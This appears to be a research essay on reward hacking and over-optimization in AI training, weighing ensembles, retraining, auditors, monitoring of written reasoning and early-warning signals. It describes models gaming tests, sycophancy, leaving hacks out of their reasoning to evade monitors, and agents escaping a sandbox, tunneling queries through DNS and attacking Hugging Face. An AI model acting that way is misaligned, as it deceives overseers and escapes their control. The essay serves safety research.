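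Even so, the doubling has probably already begun, whereas in the table it starts in two years. If everything in the top row happens twice as fast from today and alignment research keeps its old pace, the proxy fails after one year instead of two, and the remedy adds one year instead of two. The chance of success is then 13% without the remedy and 24% with it. The remedy still nearly doubles the chance, but 24% is no better than the chance without the remedy at the old pace.

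The acceleration may also continue. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent it. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.) Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who didn't work on the report, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that each improvement could speed up the next, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

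Compounding growth in capability shortens the delay a remedy provides. If capability now grew at twice the old pace, and that pace doubled every year, the proxy in the example would fail after about nine months. The remedy that would delay failure by two years at the old pace would now delay it by only six months, raising the chance of success from 10% to 16%. A second remedy of the same size would add even less time, because capability would be growing faster by then.

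Forecasts have been poor even over a few months. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic has had trouble recognizing acceleration in its own work. Zinner's comparison of successive versions of its filing shows that the company warned on October 26 that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward, and added a week later that this had already happened. Benchmark scores also reveal acceleration late, because they come after the research that produced them. Developers who expect a remedy to delay the divergence by two years may therefore not discover until well into that period that the delay is only one year.

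METR and Anthropic have also differed over when the threshold was crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still lean toward thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold. In the race model, a factor of 1.97 is as bad as a factor of 2, whichever side of a threshold it falls on.

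### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, one of the measures it proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. An AI system leads a task if it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude's share rose from less than 1% in February to about 26% in August 2026. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. The grading model found no kind of work that Claude does entirely on its own.

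This share doesn't convert directly into a speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require much more help than that, and some of it presumably comes from tasks that Claude doesn't lead. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months gives little indication of where the share will level off, and the last tasks to be automated may hold up the rest.

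### The speed of alignment research

The race between alignment and capability research depends on how much AI speeds up each, and almost all measurements so far are about capability. Cotra's argument suggests one reason for optimism. She treats capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. She estimates that the required speedup in algorithms is two to three times.

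Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experimental compute matter equally, so algorithmic progress speeds up with the square root of the speed of labor. Researchers must therefore work four to nine times as fast for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Cotra guesses that labor is currently sped up by a factor of about ten, and Anthropic's staff have informally reported a factor of about twelve.

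Alignment research that needs less compute could gain more from the same labor. Suppose AI makes alignment researchers ten times as fast too, but their progress depends 80% on labor and 20% on compute, instead of half on each. Their work would then go about 6.3 times as fast (10^0.8), while capability progress would only double in speed. If both changes started after two years in the original example, the remedy would raise the chance of success from 24% to 68%.

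That is a favorable guess about a number nobody has measured. The reports from Anthropic's staff are weak evidence even for capability research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes an earlier survey of the staff for "mostly capturing vibes" and not clearly relating to any particular kind of speed-up. AI systems may also be less useful for research whose results are hard to check. If people have to judge every important result at their old pace, alignment research may hardly speed up at all, and the chance of success with the remedy falls back to 34%.

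*Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. It proposes tracking, among other things, how researchers spend their time and how companies divide their spending between labor and capital. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its computing power between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that part of the investigation before METR reached a conclusion. The split would have been only a rough guide anyway, since safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model.

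## How much extra optimization the remedies buy, and at what price

The race model used an invented number for the size of the remedy. Researchers have measured the effects of several real remedies, though usually in nats or true reward rather than years. If developers keep the proxy fixed, each further nat of useful optimization seems to require at least 2.7 times as much data. Retraining the proxy seems to require much less data, but it works only while someone can judge the system's new outputs correctly.

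### Five reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with an ensemble of five reward models. They trained all five on the same data and varied only random details, such as the order of the data. A model with 7 billion parameters judged responses in place of people. In some runs the team flipped a quarter of its judgments, because human labelers often disagree at about that rate.

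The team tried three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four models give a strange output 1 point and the fifth gives it 9, while all five give an ordinary good answer 2 points. The strange output wins on the average, 2.6 to 2, but loses under the other two, more cautious rules.

The team tested best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, or about 8.4 nats. The true reward never fell under the cautious rules, but it did under plain averaging when the labels were noisy. The final true reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall but removed it only when combined with a penalty on drift. That penalty could be one-twentieth as strong as the one a single reward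 model needed, so it reduced performance almost not at all. Training the ensemble took fairly little compute, because all five models started from the same pretrained model.

These results give only a lower limit on the delay, and testing much further with best-of-n is hardly feasible. Drawing and scoring 12,500 samples for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. Reaching 20 nats would take 1.3 billion samples per prompt and, at the same rate, about 74 million GPU-hours.

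*Helping or Herding?* gives a reason to expect true quality to fall eventually. Google researchers trained five language models from scratch with different random starting points, then made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on the outputs that optimization favored. When used to pick the best of 16 responses, two reward models built on different language models picked different responses more than half the time. Ensembles of reward models built on different language models therefore worked better than ensembles built on a single one, but training them took much more compute.

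Even the mixed ensembles shared some errors. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote too little, summarizers trained for general quality wrote too much, and assistants overused a few stock formats. Averaging can't remove shared errors. If half the variance in each model's errors is shared by all the models, an ensemble of five cuts the variance by 40%, and an ensemble of any size cuts it by less than half.

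Using reward models from different families doesn't reliably solve this. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a cross-family ensemble produced lower-quality outputs than training with no extra check at all. Random audits, with fines deducted from the reward, improved quality when they were frequent and the fines were small. Rare audits with large fines barely changed it, even when the expected fine was the same. For example, a 1-point fine on half of all outputs has the same expected value as a 10-point fine on one output in twenty, but it requires ten times as many trustworthy judgments.

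### What a fixed set of comparisons can buy

Aouad and colleagues ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support, however well developers use them. In their model, there is a large collection of possible responses. The true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any particular prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. Developers have M comparisons between pairs of responses, and whoever chose the pairs knew neither the rewards nor the prompt. The policy starts out knowing nothing about the rewards and may move K nats from that start. Its average gain in true reward is then limited:

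gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so its rewards are normally distributed. Shifting the whole distribution upward by g raises the average reward by g with the least possible KL divergence, g²/2σ² nats. If the divergence is limited to K nats, the largest possible gain is therefore σ√(2K).

M limits the expected reward because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Developers have learned nothing about the others, so the expected reward of each is still the average. They can't do better than to pick the best suitable response among those they have compared. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable, and the best of N normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

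The table shows the limits when every response suits every prompt, so that p is 1.

| Comparisons | Useful optimization, at most | Gain in true reward, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 nats | 4.9σ |
| 10 million | 16.8 nats | 5.8σ |
| 1 billion | 21.4 nats | 6.5σ |

A million times as much data raises the largest possible gain by only about two thirds. Ten more nats of useful optimization require e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as many comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues used about 64,000 comparisons, so ten more nats would require about 1.4 billion. A company that wanted to add two nats a year would have to multiply its total number of comparisons by 7.4 every year, and after five years it would need about 22,000 times as many as it started with.

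The number of comparisons may have to grow by even more than a factor of 22,000, because that figure comes from an upper limit on what the data can do. To show that developers can get close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues construct a method that picks m responses and compares every pair. This takes about m²/2 comparisons and supports about log m nats when p is 1. Adding ten nats this way multiplies m by 22,000 and the number of comparisons by 22,000 squared, or about 485 million. Under the theorem, the smallest possible increase in comparisons lies somewhere between these two factors.

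The formula gives an upper limit on how much developers can gain, but it doesn't predict where the true reward starts to fall. An ideal proxy in this model would score each response at its expected true reward, given the comparisons. The average score would then always match the average true reward, and further optimization would neither help nor harm. Real reward models can use the same data less effectively, so the true reward may peak much earlier than the table suggests.

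### Testing the price

To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge instead of people. A smaller language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the judge compared them in pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons. The team trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, each reward model then selected the response it scored highest from a set of up to 8,192. Selecting from 8,192 responses corresponds to about 8 nats. For each amount of training data, the team recorded the highest true reward achieved across all set sizes.

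For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The slow growth also appeared with larger reward models, with noisy labels, and with a selection method that imitates reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, at least over this range.

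The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. A linear fit in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest reward model and did slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, although tests on the larger reward models favored the square root. Under either formula, each equal gain in true reward requires multiplying the data.

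The data requirement for ten more nats is a long extrapolation from these results. The largest dataset was 500 times the size of the smallest, and ten more nats would take another factor of 22,000. The experiment also only selected among responses that the original model had written, whereas reinforcement learning can make a policy produce outputs that would not appear in 8,192 draws from that model.

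### When related answers make data cheaper

The theorem assumes that responses are unrelated, so learning that one is good gives no information about any other. The experiment violates this assumption. The reward models had never seen the test prompts or the responses to them, so the theorem, read strictly, would allow almost no gain. The models did well because they generalized from answers they had seen to similar ones. The "responses" in the theorem therefore have to stand for broad kinds of answer, and nobody knows how many kinds there are.

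An invented example shows how much it can help to compare answers part by part. Suppose an answer has ten parts, each with many possible versions, and the values of the parts are independent and add up. Labelers compare versions of one part at a time and never make mistakes. A knockout tournament finds the best of 101 versions in 100 comparisons, so ten tournaments take 1,000. The ten winners together make an answer about 7.9 standard deviations above average and about 36 nats from random choice. If answers had no parts in common and had to be judged whole, the same gain would take more than 20 trillion comparisons.

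The tournaments also break another assumption, because the results of early matches determine the later ones, but this makes less difference by itself. If responses are unrelated, M comparisons involve at most 2M of them, in whatever order people choose the pairs. A tournament could reduce the increase in comparisons needed to gain ten nats from a factor of 485 million towards 22,000, but not below it. The large reduction comes from being able to improve an answer piece by piece.

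When a reward model is retrained on the policy's latest outputs, labelers spend their time on the outputs that optimization now produces, and the reward model applies what it learns to similar outputs. The figure of 22,000 therefore applies best to a fixed proxy. Aouad and colleagues don't study comparisons chosen in response to earlier results, which they leave for future work.

More data doesn't correct consistent mistakes, though. The theorem allows only for random mistakes, which average out as data accumulate. If labelers always overrate a confident tone, a thousand times as many comparisons from them would only teach the reward model to reproduce that mistake more precisely. AI judges could supply a billion comparisons at a reasonable cost, but those comparisons would contain the judges' own consistent mistakes.

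### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues tested retraining in a small simulation with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a judge with 7 billion parameters compared its answers. The team then trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it. They ran four rounds and repeated most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

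In the first round, the true reward collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance. The gap between score and true reward shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains leveled off after three rounds. Every version the team used still showed some over-optimization after the fourth round.

The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. That gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, which supports only 1.4 more nats of optimization under the formula by Aouad and colleagues. But the collapse also disappeared when the team trained each reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, so fresh comparisons seem to protect a policy in a way that the amount of data doesn't explain. We can't calculate how much extra optimization they allow from this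 result, though, because nats aren't comparable across optimization methods.

Retraining requires new judgments in every round, and if developers keep all the old ones, training the reward model takes longer each time. The most reliable method restarted the policy from the original model in every round, which lost whatever continued training might have added. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy over-optimized again in the second round and didn't recover, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting each round partway between the old starting point and the latest policy produced steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Developers who rely on retraining should therefore keep earlier versions of the system and be willing to go back to them.

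Four rounds are too few to show whether retraining resolves over-optimization or only postpones it. In the resolution that Wolf and colleagues discuss, the reward model is stable, meaning that developers can optimize a policy against it, retrain it on the results and get the same reward model back. Mathematicians have proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's output. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slight change in two scores can make the policy switch from one strategy to another. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining will converge, though it still might.

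### Retraining that reinforces a mistake

In some conditions, retraining the reward model makes its errors worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) points out that the policy's outputs determine what the next reward model learns, an effect that ordinary training ignores. The policy moves toward whatever the current reward model overrates, and the next reward model learns mostly from those outputs, which can strengthen the original error.

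In the simulation, the policy approached the true optimum and then drifted away from it, even though the reward model kept learning from correct values. This was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true goal, and a larger one often did much better. Similarly, in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the larger reward model consistently outperformed the smaller one. The simulated reward model also trained on only the 50 most recent examples, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all their examples.

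The proposed remedy makes the policy account for how its outputs will change the reward model. The simplest version compares an output's score before and after the reward model was last retrained. If the score dropped from 5 to 3, the old score was probably too high and the new one may still be, so the method subtracts a further penalty proportional to the drop.

Gauthier and colleagues tried this on a language model with 1 billion parameters. Another model compared its answers to 817 questions with those of an ordinarily trained model. The new method won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. A version with access to the simulated true preferences won 440 to 256, but developers don't have access to true preferences. The practical version is therefore a small improvement so far.

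*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead tries to shorten the gap between rounds. Its method makes small updates to the reward model while the policy trains, using information from the policy itself, so that the policy has less time to exploit any one version.

### Training a detector against an attacker

Developers can also look for flaws before the policy finds them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other. A language model called the Hacker is trained to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught, and a smaller network called the Auditor is trained to recognize its exploits. The Auditor takes as input the reward model's internal activity, which contains more information than the final score. In one test, the reward model could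 hardly separate honest answers from exploits, giving them average scores of 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's average confidence that an answer was honest was 0.89 for the honest answers and 0.21 for the exploits.

The team then trains an ordinary policy and multiplies each score by a power of the Auditor's confidence. With a power of 2, an answer with a confidence of 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and an answer with a confidence of 0.21 keeps 4%. The policy therefore gains little from an exploit, even if the reward model scores it highly.

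The table gives results for a model with 8 billion parameters. Gaming means passing visible tests by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training | Gaming | Sycophancy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 34.1% | 142 |
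| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 67.6% | 341 |
| With an ensemble of reward models | 40.6% | 49.8% | 219 |
| With a reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 32.3% | 43.1% | 184 |
| With the Auditor | 18.4% | 36.4% | 157 |

The Auditor removed more than 90% of the increase in sycophancy and length, and about 73% of the increase in gaming. The policy also solved slightly more programming problems than it did after ordinary training. The training took about 72 hours on eight GPUs and required access to the reward model's internals, which are moderate requirements for a company that trains its own reward models.

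Beigi and colleagues describe a retrained reward model as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. Their own method has a similar weakness. They freeze the Auditor before the final training, reasoning that it has already faced a Hacker that was trying to evade it. The reward model and the frozen Auditor then form a new fixed proxy. This proxy should hold against a policy that searches no better than the Hacker, but a stronger policy could find exploits that the Hacker missed.

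The Auditor also did poorly on unfamiliar exploits. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length were only slightly better than chance at recognizing gamed code, and an Auditor trained on gamed code did little better on sycophancy or length. The Hacker's exploits carried over more easily. Training it only to game code raised its sycophancy from 36% to 59%.

Continuing to train the Auditor alongside the policy might help, but Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that develop together often end up with shared blind spots instead of eliminating them.

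### From small models to strong optimizers

The policies in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and some had fewer than 1 billion. In the retraining study, the judge was about 17 times the size of the policy. Its verdicts were correct by definition, so the policy could exploit the reward model but could never fool the judge that supplied the labels. Under those conditions, retraining brings the proxy closer to the true goal, provided that the reward model can represent it. Retraining on human labels isn't guaranteed to do this once a system can write wrong answers that look right to the labelers. Small experiments with a perfect judge therefore don't test for this failure, which matters most to people who call delay worthless.

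*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) comes closer to the difficult case, in which a system becomes more capable than its judge. It trains a stronger model against a fixed, weaker judge and uses an answer checker to find out when the judge is wrong. One model learns to argue both sides of a debate, which gives it a reason to expose its own misleading arguments. Debate reduced reward hacking, measured as a loss of accuracy in the judge's verdicts. However, the test works only for questions whose answers a program can check.

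Experiments with small models can show how a remedy fails, such as through errors that ensemble members share. A more capable policy could presumably exploit the same errors. But developers would probably pair such a policy with a larger reward model, and larger reward models helped in several of these studies, so a failure with a reward model of 70 million parameters may disappear at 70 billion. Success at small scale is harder to generalize to larger models, because the small policy may just not have found the remaining flaw.

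Distance in nats is a poor guide to this risk. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a product in which an AI judge checked a system's explanations of the defects it reported. An edit to the system's prompt raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the system adopted wording the judge tended to pass, but the system got no more precise at identifying defects. Wahi argues that the danger depends on where a proxy's errors lie and what an optimizer can reach, as well as on how far the optimizer moves.

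Researchers could test whether a remedy's measured gain carries over to stronger systems by extending Gao and colleagues' comparison of two small policies. They would hold a proxy and its remedy fixed and optimize increasingly capable policies against them. If the true reward kept peaking at about the same distance, gains measured on small models would be some evidence of the gains on stronger ones. If the peak came earlier with each more capable policy, developers would have to subtract that loss from the remedy's apparent gain.

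## Whether failure gives warning, and whether developers use it

A delay is more useful if developers can tell when it is about to end. In the race model with a steady yearly chance of success, a remedy that holds off failure until the end of the fourth year gives researchers a 43% chance of finding a lasting solution in time. If a warning during the fourth year led developers to pause for a year, the chance would rise to 50%. But an absence of warnings can mislead developers, because a remedy may hide a model's exploitation of its proxy without reducing it, and their usual monitoring may not detect the difference.

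### Fewer mentions of hacking, more hacking

Many models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to monitor the reasoning of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model during training. GPT-4o detected hacks much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs, and it exposed flaws in the training environment that developers could patch during the run.

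This works only while the model keeps writing down what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts. The run was small and not part of any production model. The figures below come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

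| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The penalty acted on what the model wrote, so the model could avoid it by leaving out the incriminating words and could still earn reward for the hacks. Someone who saw only the first row would miss this and think that the penalty had removed most of the problem.

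As a rough calculation, suppose the number of hacks rose in line with the features in the second row, from 100 to 126. Hacks that the model didn't mention then rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. A monitor that caught every mentioned hack and no others would have recorded a 10% fall in hacking when hacking had risen by about a quarter. On these figures, the number of mentioned hacks fell so little that most of the 61% drop came from the model using fewer telltale words.

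In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence, although it comes from only two small runs. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The penalty was therefore no delaying remedy at all. A real one would have lowered the second row, at least for a while.

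### When the written reasoning becomes less useful

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored, warned that readable reasoning might be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Developers have not always protected it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of Anthropic's August report, lists in its contents an entry on exposing written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers say that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

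Developers may also not know how reliable this kind of monitoring is. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model with this ability could presumably avoid mentioning a hack in its reasoning if training encouraged this.

Even a limit on drift from the starting model might lead a model to leave cheating out of its written reasoning, because the limit applies to the reasoning as well as the answer. If the starting model rarely wrote about cheating, a model that learns to cheat receives a smaller penalty when it doesn't mention it. Preliminary experiments on coding tasks suggest that this can happen.

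A better check doesn't depend on the model's honesty. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants hacks that a program can detect in a well-known set of programming and command-line tasks. Researchers can then count how often a model uses one, without relying on human inspection or an AI judge. They can also test whether a warning in the prompt prevents hacks that it doesn't cover. However, people can only plant hacks they have thought of, and a model that recognizes a planted hack may avoid it and hack elsewhere.

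*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A working remedy would lower the rate of cheating, but after Google's experience, developers should want to see the rate fall on a measure that nobody has used in training.

### A precursor to hacking

A warning would be more useful if it came before the hacking. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for something that a model learns before it starts hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests its programs passed in an incomplete set. They measured the true goal with a complete set of tests that they didn't use in training.

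The incomplete tests had three loopholes. In one, a program asked to sort a list could return an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with. The program would pass without sorting anything, because the test checks whether the output equals the correct list.

At intervals during training, the team showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked three questions about each:

- Does the program solve the task?
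- Would a limited set of tests accept it?
- Is there some mechanism by which it could pass the tests without solving the task?

Two AI judges graded the answers from 0 to 5. The precursor score is the share of known hacks for which the model got at least 4 on all three questions. A model with a high score understands how the proxy differs from the task, whether or not it exploits the difference.

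| Training step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 | The model began to judge correctness well |
| 47 | It began to predict what the tests would accept |
| About 100 | Success on the complete tests peaked at 49% |
| 103 | It began to explain how exploits work |
| 124 | The precursor score passed 0.35 |
| 164 | Sustained hacking began, at 25% of the model's programs |

The score therefore gave about 40 steps' warning of sustained hacking. It also identified models that looked safe but would soon hack often. When less than 5% of a model's programs were hacks but its precursor score was high, the hack rate 20 steps later averaged 37%. Models that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%.

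The warning came late in another sense, because success on the complete tests had peaked about 24 steps before the score passed 0.35. That success rate eventually fell to 12%. The proxy and the true goal had already begun to diverge, partly because the model was writing more programs that passed the incomplete tests but only partly solved the task. To stop at the peak, a developer would have had to act on the earlier signs in the table, at steps 27 and 47. Those signs are hard to treat as alarms, because a good programmer should also be able to judge a program and predict its test results.

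Someone reading only the model's written reasoning would have missed nearly a third of the understanding of exploits that the team could draw out with direct questions. Early in training, at step 40, the model's reasoning about known hacks treated them as correct solutions 82% of the time and as incorrect 11% of the time, so a monitor looking for an admission of cheating would have found little. By step 200, it treated them as correct 14% of the time and as incorrect 74% of the time.

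### What removing the reward for hacking left behind

At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and continued training them with different rewards. When they closed two of the loopholes, the model switched to the remaining one, which then accounted for 85–91% of its hacks. This is a controlled example of what Yudkowsky calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". Questions about the remaining loophole gave 12 to 17 steps' warning of the switch.

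Another copy trained on the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its precursor score hardly changed. After 80 steps, the team restored the incomplete tests. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

Unlike Google's accidental penalty, the complete tests did prevent hacking while they were in use. But the model kept what it had learned about exploits, so a developer watching only the hack rate would have underestimated how quickly hacking could start again. Developers who replace a flawed proxy should therefore expect less warning the next time a similar flaw appears.

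### Too small to give a warning

The experiment also shows how tests on small models can mislead. The team trained models of different sizes on the same incomplete tests.

| Model size | Precursor score after training | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

Someone who tried the tests on the smallest model would have seen little hacking and little sign that any was coming. Beigi and colleagues call this pattern threshold-like. Three model sizes are too few to show how sharp the threshold is, and the smallest model might have learned to hack with more training. Still, a proxy that is safe for one model may fail badly for a model less than five times the size.

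It is less clear whether the precursor could warn developers of strong systems. The three questions amount to a code review, and a frontier model can probably give good answers to them before reinforcement learning starts. Its score would then be high from the beginning, so it couldn't signal a change. Better understanding also doesn't always lead to more hacking. An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 had the highest score among models of that size, 0.82, but a lower hack rate than other models that had been through similar training.

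The test also depends on a set of known hacks, so it may not measure a model's understanding of flaws that people haven't found. Another weakness is that the team chose the 0.35 threshold to describe the results and didn't set it in advance. I think the score is promising for mid-sized models in environments whose flaws people understand.

Developers might be able to use the model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. The team could predict the three abilities slightly earlier from this activity than from the answers. When they removed the corresponding patterns, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while ordinary coding accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%. But the change also reduced partly correct solutions and increased outright failures, so the team doesn't present it as a remedy without drawbacks. If developers trained against any of these signals, they would turn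 the signal into another proxy, with the same risk as Google's penalty or a long series of retries under the bumpers strategy.

### Whether small failures teach enough

Optimism about alignment often depends on failures being survivable. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted by Transformer, thinks alignment is much easier than expected because people can fail many times, remain safe and learn from their mistakes. He doesn't expect a new model to give anyone a decisive advantage, because training one takes a lot of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth. If he is right, no single failure is the critical try that Carlsmith describes.

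Researchers can also deliberately induce a flaw in a model and try alignment methods on it. Hubinger values these "model organisms" because they let researchers fail and try again.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step. But he says they are still working in "easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt expects many methods to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the problem changes because a system gains many more possible actions as it becomes more powerful than people, including ways to hide what it has done.

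These views conflict less than they seem to, because Garriga-Alonso's argument is strongest for systems whose mistakes people can recognize and survive, while Leike's caution is about the systems that come afterward. A defender of delay needs lessons to carry over only as far as models that could substantially speed up AI research. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers make roughly this claim in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. They think current models are probably similar enough to such models for progress on one to have a good chance of transferring to the other.

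Even if capability grows smoothly, developers may have too little time to learn from failures. If it grows twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic's recent models, developers have half as long to study the failures at each level before reaching the next. Transformer reports that Yudkowsky still fears there won't be enough time to iterate.

He also has reason to worry about complacency. In his example of the AI that makes people happy, the designers could grow more confident with each patch that seems to work, and a record of solved problems makes the next warning look routine.

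Arbital recommends fixing a seemingly harmless flaw without first having to imagine the damage it could do. For example, companies used to send automated emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't control, assuming replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and received bounced messages containing bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A careful engineer might have foreseen this, but it is better not to rely on such foresight.

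Both sides can learn from small failures. Someone with the security mindset takes a harmless hack as evidence that the whole design is wrong, while someone who trusts iteration fixes the hack and checks whether it comes back. The second approach is reasonable if developers look hard for a recurrence and would change their plans if they found one.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had a chance to test this approach in July 2026, when thousands of its AI agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing models. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and shut it down. It then paused training for two weeks from late July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

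OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, together with tighter security and monitoring. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it was also shifting resources toward safety. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.

An earlier warning had come in June, when an agent bypassed restrictions on a website for Australian Medicare statistics, but OpenAI didn't notify the authorities until September. By the middle of that month, its review of past activity had found about 24 incidents, according to 罗 (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*. If the company had caught and understood the June incident at the time, it would have had several weeks to tighten its sandboxes before the attack on Hugging Face.

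The new measures failed on September 20. An agent had to identify the author of an article without access to the live internet. After trying its search tool and a direct connection, it found that it could still use DNS, the system that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. It hid questions to a public chatbot inside lookup requests and received the answers the same way. According to 罗, the agent first tested the channel by asking for the capital of France.

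The alarm went off within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed, and that someone ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. The team had been unsure whether to stop it. Monitors had also not properly flagged earlier attempts to reach outside services, and the system that watched for unusual DNS traffic didn't cover this environment.

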